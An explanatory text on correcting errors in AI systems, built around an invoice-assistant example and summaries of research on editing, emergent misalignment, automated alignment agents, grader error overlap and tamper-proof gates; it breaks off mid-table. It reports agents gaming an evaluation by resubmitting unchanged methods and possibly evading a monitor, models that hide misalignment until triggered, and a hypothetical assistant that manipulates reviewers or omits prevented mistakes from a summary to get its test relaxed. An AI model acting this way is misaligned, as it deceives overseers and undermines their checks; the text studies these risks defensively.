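A sensible default is the narrowest update that covers every case of the error. If the index holds one outdated contract, someone should replace that contract. Retraining the decision model to treat a price of £12 as suspect would take a week, and the model would be wrong again if the supplier's price went back up to £12. But an update can be too narrow. If nobody tells the records team when a contract changes, replacing old contracts one at a time won't stop others from going out of date.

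Undoing a change to one component doesn't undo what other components learned from it. By the time the firm corrects its index, the retraining job may have run for weeks on approvals that relied on the old contract, and those approvals are still in the training file.

A firm can also make a quick repair first and a thorough one later, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling back to the old model. A rollback restores the old version's faults too, so it mostly gives the firm time to work on a lasting fix.

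### Correctors outside the model

An external corrector is a small program that reads a model's internal activations and overrides or rejects some of its decisions, without changing the model's weights. It appeals to owners who lack the computing power, time or training data to retrain the model.

Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, describe the system's state on each case as a point x in a space of n dimensions. Their corrector computes

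l(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn + b

and intervenes when the result is positive. Geometrically, this draws a flat boundary with the known error on one side and, ideally, every other case on the other. An engineer can find the weights w in a single calculation, without repeated rounds of training.

It seems unlikely that a flat boundary could isolate one error without catching many correct decisions. In three dimensions it usually can't. Among 1,000 random points in a ball, most have other points on every side, so no plane can cut off just one of them. In high dimensions, however, a plane can cut off almost any point. The proof assumes that the points are independent and spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and it has two steps:

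1. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. The share within a distance ε of the surface is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For n = 50 and ε = 0.2, this is 99.9986 per cent, so the error almost certainly lies in this outer layer.
2. Draw a plane at right angles to the line from the centre to the error, at a distance 1 − ε from the centre. It cuts off a cap that contains the error. The cap's share of the ball's volume is at most ρ^n/2, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²). Here ρ = 0.6, and the share is at most about 4 × 10^−12.

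The probability that a plane separates the error from M other points is therefore at least

(1 − (1 − ε)^n) · (1 − ρ^n/2)^M

With 50 dimensions and a billion other points, this is about 0.996.

Real activations are not spread evenly through a ball. Gorban and colleagues extend the result to ellipsoids and demonstrate it for two other distributions, but they only conjecture that it holds widely. In addition, n should be the number of directions in which the data actually vary. In a later experiment by several of the same researchers, a network produced 512 numbers for each image, but 14 directions accounted for 99.87 per cent of the variation. For n = 14 and a billion points, the formula's best guarantee is about 0.23.

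Because the cap is so small, a corrector that leaves a billion correct decisions unchanged will also miss the next error, unless that error falls very close to the first. Gorban and colleagues require correctors to generalise and note that linear units have done so in other settings, but the theorem doesn't show that they will here. The method should therefore work for errors that cluster, such as misreadings of one supplier's invoices.

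Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, drop the assumptions about dimension and distribution. Their corrector either accepts a classifier's label or rejects it. For each label, an engineer builds it as follows:

1. Collect cases with known answers that nobody used to build the classifier, and keep those to which the classifier gave this label.
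2. Reduce the activations for each case to a single score.
3. Choose a threshold so that a share Δ of the known errors score at or below it.
4. Reject the label on any new case that scores at or below the threshold.

If M is the number of known errors, the probability of rejecting a new error is at least the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of

(Δ − ε) · (1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

Here ε allows for the chance that the known errors are unrepresentative, and the second factor is a lower limit on the probability that ε is big enough. With Δ = 0.9, the guarantee is about 67 per cent for 50 known errors, 82 per cent for 500 and 87 per cent for 5,000. A similar formula gives an upper limit on how often the corrector rejects correct labels. Raising Δ catches more errors, but it also raises the threshold, so more correct labels fall below it.

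The guarantee requires the known cases to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. This condition would fail if the invoice firm's suppliers changed their layouts. The engineer must also choose the classifier, the activations and the scoring rule without using the known cases.

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on photographs of broken pottery, which a neural network had to sort into five vessel forms. The network was right on about 42 per cent of 887 test images. The corrector accepted 157 of the network's labels, and 108 of those (69 per cent) were right. It rejected the other 730, of which about 260 were right. For two of the five forms, it accepted 58 and 73 per cent of the errors, above the theoretical limits of 39 and 46 per cent. The researchers attribute this to small numbers, since those forms had only 12 and 15 errors. But they had also used the known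 cases to choose the scoring rule, so the guarantee did not strictly apply.

The corrector can reject a wrong label but can't supply the right one. That may be enough for the invoice assistant, which can refer rejected labels to staff. The corrector is now a component too, and because it reads the model's activations, the engineer will probably have to rebuild it whenever she retrains the model.

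### Separating proposals from safety decisions

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes an architecture designed to leave the main model unchanged. A Proposer suggests an action, and a separate Safety Oracle gives it a safety score and reports how uncertain that score is. A layer around the oracle measures how thoroughly similar cases have been audited. An enforcement program then applies a written policy. If the score is too uncertain or similar cases have had too little auditing, the program stops the action and sends the case for audit. Otherwise, it blocks actions that score as unsafe and allows the rest.

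In the running example, a patient reports dizziness after starting a new medicine, and a hospital's assistant drafts a reassuring reply. If nobody has audited enough cases like this, the reply is not sent, even if the oracle rates it as safe.

When auditors confirm a failure, engineers patch the oracle, its thresholds or the audit records, and leave the Proposer unchanged. They test the patch on earlier cases, sign it and give it a version number, then release it to some installations before others. If the patch causes trouble, they restore the previous version. This approach keeps each repair small enough for one person to review, and it works even when a vendor controls the Proposer and won't change it.

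Malomgré and Simoens tested the design in two simple settings. In the first, the oracle was a learned reward function over a three-dimensional space, and it wrongly rewarded 4,927 of 8,000 sampled points. After 12 rounds of patches, it rewarded none of these and still rewarded all 783 points that it should. In the second, a simulated patient assistant handled 15 fixed cases. At first the system allowed six replies and escalated nine. After two rounds of patches, it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none. In both settings, they measured success on the same points or cases that had guided the patches, so the results show that the patching process can be carried out, but not that a patch works on new cases. Malomgré and Simoens don't claim that the system is safe for production or clinically valid.

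The separation does not correct the Proposer's errors. Suppose the invoice assistant's decision model approves 20 invoices a day that charge for delivery twice, and the firm adds a rule that blocks them. (All figures for the invoice firm are again illustrative.) The rule stops the overpayments, but the model still makes the same 20 mistakes a day, and reviewers have 20 more invoices to read. If another department uses the model without the rule, the overpayments return. Blocking also doesn't help when the model refuses an honest invoice. The enforcement program can send a proposal back for revision, but the Proposer still has to produce a better one. Like any other evaluator, the oracle is useful only if its error overlap with the Proposer is low.

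### How weight updates go wrong

Changing the weights can remove the Proposer's error itself. The usual risk is that the repair works only for the wording someone tested.

A knowledge editing method tries to change one fact in a language model by altering a small part of its weights. It finds the internal activation that most affects the answer, often the one at the last word of the subject's name, and adjusts the weights so that this activation leads to the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English. After the edit, the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". It also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", which contradicts the edit.

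Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on two models, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table gives their results for a well-known method, MEMIT, on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Gives the new answer to the edited sentence | Gives it after "is not" as well | Correctly judges a statement of the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
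| ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |

The last column shows how the edited model did when asked whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. It did worse than random guessing on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits exploit shortcuts, which link a name to a word regardless of the surrounding sentence. Their claim that every method collapses under negation is a little too strong, since the models handled "is not" fairly well on Wiki-Counterfact, but the true-or-false results support their general point.

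Unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, could fail in a similar way. A model that no longer answers the tested question may still reveal the information when someone asks differently.

Weight updates can also damage abilities they weren't meant to change. The Qwen model that learned wrong answers about percentages got worse at other mathematics problems too. Damage may build up over repeated updates. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that current editing methods fail catastrophically over many sequential edits. Networks that developers keep retraining can also lose some of their ability to learn.

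One surprising side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The paper then tested two methods of repairing the model by steering its activations towards honesty. The method that did better on the honesty test raised the score to 79.4 per cent, well above the original, but 24.2 per cent of answers were still misaligned. An engineer who checked only honesty would have missed the remaining misalignment.

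Whether an update causes wider damage seems to depend on what the model learns from the data. Training a model on insecure code can produce broad misalignment, but the effect largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in the model's activations that exist before the training starts. When the experimenters removed those directions from the activations throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing them from the weight updates instead lowered it only to 26.6 per cent, and editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency. If that result holds for other models, preventing this damage may be easier than repairing it.

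Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the measurements are not very reliable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across test questions. None of the several learning schedules they tried clearly reduced the harm while teaching the narrow task equally well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that some treatments hide the problem, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

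### Letting AI systems search for the repair

If repairs to weights are this unreliable, developers need to try many and test each one widely. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents do this. Anthropic first published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version has a more modest title and changes the description of the methods from "preserving capability" to "largely preserving" it.

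The study covers ten failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, obeying jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful compliance) and obeying prompt injections (instructions hidden in data). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to repair a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

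share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. This discourages repairs that fit only one benchmark. When the agents had just one benchmark, their repairs did not generalise.

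Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each failure, they also hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every failure in simulated conversations. According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the safety gap, depending on the failure.

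For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the capability check, which suggests that a repair can easily damage something else.

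The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. In Anthropic's most striking result, the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and people closed 20 per cent, but this compares the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with an average human proposal. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20 per cent. The study is better evidence that agents can search cheaply than that they have better ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher was paid $150.

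In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for scores on the same kind of audit that measured its success.

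A monitor and a second review detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reports. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat might evade this monitor.

The main limit is that the agents need a benchmark to improve on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that people can't easily check, so automated work on them could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. New failures also have no benchmark until someone discovers them. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. It could not find a single root cause, and it later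 added tests for the behaviour. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### An acceptance test for updates

Before releasing an update, a firm should test it on five groups of cases, most of which come from research on knowledge editing. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it names a new employer for Tim Cook, who works for Apple.

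1. **The original case.** The model should complete "Tim Cook, who works for" with the new employer.
2. **Paraphrases.** It should do the same for "Tim Cook, who is employed by".
3. **Neighbouring cases that should change.** If someone asks whether Tim Cook still works for Apple, the answer should now be no.
4. **Cases that should not change.** Kevan Parekh, another Apple employee, should still work for Apple.
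5. **Downstream components.** Any program that uses the model's answers should work at least as well as before.

The criterion for success matters as much as the choice of test cases. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) requires the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, to include the new answer and never mention the old one. This stricter rule catches models that begin with the new answer and then revert to the old one. For the fourth group, cases close to the edit are more informative than remote ones. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) gives an example in which an edit about Superman is paired with a question about baseball records, whose answer even an imprecise edit might not affect.

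The invoice firm can apply the same test to its extractor. Some suppliers print two prices on each invoice, one before tax and one with 20 per cent tax added. The extractor picks the price with tax, £12 for a £10 box, but the contracts list prices before tax. Over months of retraining, the decision model has learned to treat prices 20 per cent above the contract as normal for these suppliers. An engineer then fixes the extractor so that it picks the price before tax.

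| Group | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The invoice that prompted the fix | The extractor now reads £10 |
| Paraphrases | 40 new scans of it, some tilted or faint | All 40 correct |
| Neighbours that should change | 200 other invoices that print two prices | All 200 correct, up from none |
| Cases that should not change | 300 invoices that print one price | All 300 readings as before |
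| Downstream components | The assistant's decisions on 1,000 invoices, including the 200 above | 86 wrong, up from 16 |

The extractor passes every test of its own output, but the assistant now makes 70 errors on the 200 invoices with two prices, where it made none before. Of these invoices, 190 are correctly priced and 10 overcharge by 20 per cent. Before the fix, the decision model received £12 for the correctly priced invoices and approved them, and received £14.40 for the overcharges and referred them. Now it receives £10 for the correctly priced invoices and refers 60 of them because that price is unfamiliar. It receives £12 for the overcharges and approves all 10.

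The firm should therefore retrain the decision model before it releases the new extractor. The old training file pairs a reading of £12 with "approve", so the engineer first has to rebuild the file by running the new extractor over the stored scans. Otherwise the model will learn from old and new readings that contradict each other. If the retrained model passes, the firm should release it with the new extractor and record that the two belong together, because rolling back only one would restore the mismatch. If other departments need the correct price sooner, a small program can add the 20 per cent back for the old decision model alone, as long as someone remembers to remove it later.

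Retraining the downstream model doesn't always solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better but leaves a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain it. They demonstrated this in a system for self-driving cars, where one model estimates distances and others use its output to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, one car detector's precision score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and the matching pedestrian detector's fell from 34.42 to 27.64.

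The new version was better at short distances but worse at long ones. Most cars were far away, so the car detector lost information it needed. The pedestrian detector's problem was its training data. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was better, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new version raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. If retraining fails at the invoice firm, an engineer should check whether the new readings lack something the decision model needs or whether the model is learning from the wrong examples.

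The firm should also count the decisions that go from right to wrong, because the total can improve even when some decisions get worse, as happened with the foreign-currency invoices. A small sample can also miss such damage. If none of the 300 unchanged cases goes wrong, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 1 per cent, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

The firm should still fix the extractor, even though the assistant made fewer mistakes with the old one, because the decision model's adjustment works only while everything around it stays the same. If the tax rate changes, or a new supplier prints two prices, the assistant will start making mistakes again, and nobody will remember that it had learned to compensate for the wrong number.

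## Correcting the evaluators and the update process

The engineer who fixed the invoice extractor relied on a clerk's typed copies, reviewers' verdicts and a program that counted the assistant's wrong decisions. If any of these had been faulty, she might have released a bad fix or thrown away a good one. They are components too, so each needs to be checked, and whoever or whatever checks them also needs to be checked.

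### Where a chain of checkers ends

If each of a system's n components has another component as its checker, then moving from any component to its checker, then to that checker's checker, and so on eventually leads to a loop. After n moves, the list of components visited has n + 1 entries, so at least one component must appear twice. The chain can avoid a loop only by leaving the system or by stopping at something that nobody checks. Giving components several checkers makes no difference, because the argument works whichever one is followed.

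At the invoice firm, the grader marks the decision model's work, a reviewer rechecks some of the grader's verdicts, and a colleague redoes some of the reviewer's cases. The reviewer and the colleague may swap roles the following week, so that each has their work checked by the other.

A loop can settle on a shared mistake. Suppose the grader and the reviewers disagree about part payments for partial deliveries. An engineer edits the grader's instructions until its verdicts match the reviewers', and the team leader trains new reviewers on the grader's verdicts. Agreement rises from 90 to 99 per cent (all figures for the firm are again illustrative), but it would have risen whether or not the contracts allow part payments, because nobody checked the contracts.

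If the firm hired outside accountants to check the reviewers, and their report could change how the reviewers work, the accountants would also be a component of the system. A mistake in their report could then change what the system does.

Stopping at an unchecked component is at least honest, but an error there can last indefinitely and affect everything that depends on it. If the program that compares old and new models reads the wrong column, it will keep blocking good models and releasing bad ones.

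The formal requirement calls for a check on every component, so any finite system that meets it must contain a loop. Some loops are harmless. The requirement forbids a component from helping to produce its own reference on the same case, but two reviewers can check each other's work on different invoices without breaking that rule. If both consult the signed contract, the loop includes evidence beyond a colleague's opinion. The contract might still be wrong, so the loop has no perfectly reliable starting point.

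### Learning without a gold standard

Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* is about how a machine could learn under these conditions. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of what one should do. His main example is language. Children hear speech full of slips, native speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence, and linguists still can't write down all the rules of grammar. No single source is completely reliable, yet nearly everyone learns to speak correctly.

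Demski concludes that a learner should not treat any feedback as final. One way to allow for this is to attach a probability to the feedback. A reviewer could say that an invoice is 90 per cent likely to be valid, but then the system depends on that number being right. She could instead report only the strength of her evidence, for instance nine to one in favour of the invoice being valid. A system that began at 50 per cent would then move to 90 per cent, while one that had good reason to begin at 10 per cent would move only to 50 per cent.

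He also wants the system to be able to reinterpret old feedback. It might learn that a reviewer is less careful just before lunch, or that people who call a result "weird" sometimes mean unusual and sometimes mean bad.

A second conclusion concerns the loss function, the measure of a learner's error that training is meant to reduce. If designers can't write down what the firm values, they can have the system learn it from the reviewers' decisions. They then need a formula for how well it has learned, and that formula might reward agreement with reviewers who are wrong. The system could learn this second formula too, but that would require a third. Demski thinks each step helps, but, as in the regress of checkers, there is always one more formula that nobody has got exactly right.

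He proposes a single system that learns at all the levels together. People can't give separate feedback on an unlimited number of levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to others. Suppose the firm discovers that its reviewers overlook second delivery charges. Ideally, this would lower the system's confidence in the reviewers' past approvals, in the grader trained on them, and in the release test that uses both. At present, somebody has to remember to correct all three.

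Demski also wants people to be able to give feedback on how the system reached an answer. For example, an assistant may approve a valid invoice because the supplier's logo looks familiar. Checking only the decision would reward that reasoning, since the decision was right.

### Why a separate supervisor doesn't solve the problem

An obvious way to give feedback on reasoning is to add a supervising model that reads the assistant's reasoning and learns from people which kinds are bad. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up by Demski, objects that people can't give the same sort of feedback about the supervisor. In its two-level example, first-level hypotheses predict data and second-level hypotheses predict which first-level ones are harmful. People give feedback only on the first level, but without a special reason to think otherwise, the second level is just as likely to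 contain harmful hypotheses. Adding a third level to catch these would leave that level without feedback.

Doing without a supervisor and ruling out bad hypotheses by hand has a different drawback. Suppose a learner has three explanations for the approvals it has seen:

| Explanation | Before | After a reviewer rules out the second |
|---|---|---|
| The price matches the contract | 60% | 75% |
| The invoice cites a contract clause | 20% | 0% |
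| The invoice cites an order number | 20% | 25% |

The probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so when the second explanation's probability falls, those of the other two rise. The third becomes more probable even though it has much the same fault as the second. Demski wants a system that would recognise the similarity and lower the probability of both, because people will never have time to find every bad hypothesis themselves.

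A reader of *Four Motivations* suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges them and uses those judgements to modify the system, occasionally including itself. The reader worried that such a component might accidentally remove its own ability to make good changes, but thought the difficulties were manageable. Demski agreed that the obstacle might not take many years to overcome, but said it isn't trivial. Each hypothesis would include an assessment of which hypotheses deserve trust, possibly including itself. A new observation would change the credibility of some hypotheses directly, and of others indirectly, by changing the credibility of the hypotheses that support them. It is unclear how these indirect effects should work, and they seem to violate Bayes's rule, the standard method of revising probabilities.

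*Learning Normativity* includes one attempt at a solution, built from quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 10 per cent of a range of options thought to be safe, rather than taking the option with the highest estimated value, because the estimate may be wrong. Demski has quantilizers choose the value estimates, the safe range and the percentage that other quantilizers use, until a further round would change nothing.

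He acknowledges two weaknesses in this approach. The system translates each piece of feedback into an update only once, so it can't reinterpret the feedback later. A harmful set of starting choices could also select successors that look harmless but have subtle bugs, and then disappear before anyone gives feedback that could correct it. The invoice firm would face a similar problem, because fixing a faulty retraining job does not repair the models it has already trained.

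### The argument for complete feedback

Demski also argues for complete feedback, which lets a trainer push against any belief a system holds. The argument uses logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

*Logical Induction* (2016) represents beliefs as prices in a market. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if a certain large number is prime. If the ticket costs 60p, the market's probability that the number is prime is 60 per cent. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell these tickets. A separate process, which works like a theorem prover, keeps publishing claims it has established.

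Suppose the opposite ticket, which pays £1 if the number is not prime, costs 50p. A trader who sells one of each collects £1.10 and must pay out exactly £1, whether or not the number is prime. If the market kept producing prices like these, the trader could profit without limit or risk. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs efficiently can exploit it. The central theorem shows that a computer can generate prices that meet this criterion for any process of this kind. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the result as a partial solution to the problem of reasoners who don't know all the consequences of what they know.

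Demski's addition lets the trainer put any trader into the market. A trader that buys the claim "the firm should not pay for delivery twice" raises that claim's price. The trainer can also oppose a trader by inserting a second one that works out all of the first one's trades and makes the opposite trades. This lets people oppose a whole way of thinking as well as single claims.

A system that receives only rewards offers no such access. Suppose it is considering two hypotheses about the invoice reviewers. The first is that they reward correct payments, and the second is that they reward payments they believe are correct. The reviewers are mistaken about five of 100 invoices. The first hypothesis predicts 95 of their responses and the second predicts all 100, so the evidence favours the second. But a system that acts on the second hypothesis has a reason to deceive the reviewers. More rewards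 won't help, because the second hypothesis predicts whatever rewards the reviewers give.

Training a system only to make true predictions leaves another gap, because a prediction can help cause the outcome it describes. If an assistant forecasts that a supplier will fail, the firm may cancel its orders, and the supplier may fail as a result. If the assistant had forecast survival, the firm might have kept ordering, and that forecast would have come true too. Scoring forecasts for accuracy gives the assistant no reason to prefer either one, even though failure is worse for the supplier.

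Partial feedback can leave harmful hypotheses that more of the same feedback will never rule out, so Demski regards complete feedback as necessary, though not sufficient. A harmful hypothesis that the trainer misses could gain influence by leading the system to manipulate the trainer into reinforcing it.

Among other objections, a commenter argued that logical induction is about beliefs, while corrigibility is about desires. The commenter found it odd to want to be able to convince an AI that the sky is green, and hardly a central example of correcting it. Demski replied that the distinction offers little protection. A learner that can consider a wide enough range of hypotheses may learn to act like an agent, even if its designers wanted only predictions. Published beliefs also affect the world, as the supplier's failure illustrates. And users can easily turn a good predictor into something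 like an agent by asking it how to achieve their goals.

The commenter also doubted that such corrections would last. If training constantly changes a system to reduce some loss, and a person makes an edit that increases the loss, further training may counteract the edit. This happened at the invoice firm when retraining on a file of old approvals brought back mistakes that staff had removed. The commenter saw no such conflict where any of several forecasts would come true if chosen, because choosing one over another doesn't reduce accuracy.

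This second objection seems right, and it applies to the market itself. A trader that bets against claims that later prove true will lose its money and therefore its influence. This is good when the trainer was wrong about a fact, but it means that inserting a trader has a lasting effect mainly on questions the evidence doesn't settle.

The commenter also questioned whether a system needs to consider such a wide range of hypotheses. If designers restrict its beliefs to simple models that can't contain a scheming hypothesis, partial feedback might be enough. Complete feedback is therefore necessary only for learners with a rich set of hypotheses. Large neural networks are probably such learners, but not every component of a system is.

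Demski leaves unsolved the problem of which feedback should count. He calls feedback legitimate if the system didn't obtain it by manipulating people. Suppose a fraudster bribes a reviewer to mark his invoices as valid. If the assistant accepts all feedback, the fraudster controls it. If the assistant may reject feedback it considers corrupt, it could also reject an honest correction, and might even modify itself to ignore such corrections in future. Demski asks whether one design can remove the incentives both to manipulate people and to ignore their feedback, but he doesn't claim to have one.

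### A gate that the agent can't change

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) consider agents that can edit their own learning machinery. They want a gate to confirm, before an agent adopts an edit, that its performance will not fall and that people will still be able to teach it. They point out that the gate is useless if the agent can loosen, bypass or delete it.

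They suggest several places to put the gate, including a monitor that nobody can alter, an outside approval system and the hardware. They say that each option has limits but don't examine them. For example, an unalterable monitor keeps its bugs forever, and an outside approver has blind spots. They also suggest cryptographic logs, which can prove that somebody made a bad edit but can't prevent it. The paper's one small experiment concerns how learners respond to correction, and it doesn't test a gate.

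Wang and colleagues seem to contradict Demski, who wants every part of the system to be open to feedback. One way to reconcile them is to let people, but not the agent, correct the gate. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Who can change the gate | If the gate has a fault | If a looser gate would raise the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The fault is permanent | The agent can't loosen the gate |
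| The agent alone | Repair depends on the agent | The agent can loosen it |
| People and the agent | People can repair it | The agent can loosen it and undo their repairs |
| People alone | People can repair it if they notice | The agent can loosen it only by influencing people |

The last arrangement is the best of the four, and it removes the direct contradiction between the two demands. Demski's demand is about what people can give feedback on, while Wang and colleagues' is about what the agent can overwrite, so a gate can satisfy both.

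But the agent's influence on people remains a problem. Suppose the accounts manager decides how strict the release test should be after reading a monthly summary that the assistant writes. If the summary leaves out the mistakes that the test prevented, the test will look needlessly strict, and she may relax it. The assistant would then have changed the test without having permission to edit it. The manager could take her figures from the payment ledger instead, which closes this path. She can't block all of the assistant's influence, though, because she needs to know what it is doing, so the question of legitimate feedback arises again.

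The arrangement also gives up the sharing between levels that Demski wanted. When reviewers teach the decision model to notice double delivery charges, a gate outside the model stays the same. Somebody has to add double charges to the release test by hand. Otherwise, the gate may let through a later model that no longer notices them.

"Correctable by people, not by the agent" is therefore a good rule about who may make corrections, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether they are right. The rule is realistic for a release test of 200 invoices, which a manager can read and understand.

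### The trusted base

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In practice, they handle their last checker by identifying the trusted base, which is everything where a bug could lead them to accept a program that doesn't do what its author intended. If they have proved the software correct but not the processor, the processor is in the trusted base. So are the program that checks the proof, the operating system it runs on, and the specification, which may not express what the author wanted.

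Engineers can't eliminate everything on this list, so they try to shorten it. One method is to let a large, unreliable program search for a proof and have a small, simple program check every step. A bug in the search program wastes time, but only a bug in the checker can lead engineers to accept a false proof. Another method is to prove more at once, for example by also verifying the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into machine instructions. They then no longer have to trust their description of the programming language, because a mistake in it would either make the larger proof fail or not matter.

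The invoice firm can also ask what would have to be wrong for it to accept a bad repair. If it relies on the grader's score, the fault could be in the grader, its instructions, the contract index it reads, or any training data behind them. If a clerk instead compares 200 randomly chosen decisions with the signed contracts and a recount of the boxes, the trusted base is the random selection, the clerk, the paper contracts, the recount, and a short program that adds up the disagreements. The firm can still use the grader to find errors, but it no longer has to rely on the grader's score when deciding whether to accept a repair.

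This deliberately ends the regress at a few simple things that people can inspect from time to time. The list of these things needs an owner, who should notice if a convenient new tool becomes part of it. For example, if the clerk starts looking up contracts in the index because the filing cabinet is too far away, the index is part of the trusted base again.

The comparison with formal verification has limits. A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, whereas checking a sample can only show that a high error rate is unlikely. Even if the clerk finds no errors in 200 decisions, the true error rate could be about 1.5 per cent, since at that rate there is still about a 5 per cent chance of finding none (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). Nobody can write an exact specification of good judgement, and trusting a clerk is much more complicated than trusting a twenty-line program.

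### How often model graders repeat errors

Human checkers are expensive, so firms will want language models to do most of the checking. How much of the trusted base they can leave to a model depends mainly on error overlap.

The most direct measurement comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, models accepted 71.0 per cent of their own wrong answers, an error overlap of 0.71. Some of this was general leniency, so every model also judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had produced them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting its own error were 2.32 to 8.53 times the odds of it accepting another model's. For example, a judge that accepts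 half of other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

Hiding the original answer didn't help much, because models that solved the problem again from scratch repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0 per cent of cases. Jin and colleagues also used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of self-correction. Across the five datasets, between 66.9 and 96.0 per cent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and at most 5.9 per cent were right. These were fairly small open models on a task they found hard, and the verdicts were wrong nearly half the time. Stronger graders would presumably accept fewer errors, but these results are a good reason not to let a component grade itself.

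*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gained little from verifying their own solutions, and that a verifier from another model family often helped more. But models from different companies also share many errors, and three other studies measured how many.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no explanation. For the errors each decision model was most confident about, it counted how often language models gave the same wrong verdict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok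 4.5, to choose the better of two responses.

| Source | What it measured | Observed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm leaderboard | Two wrong models choose the same wrong answer | 60% | 33% |
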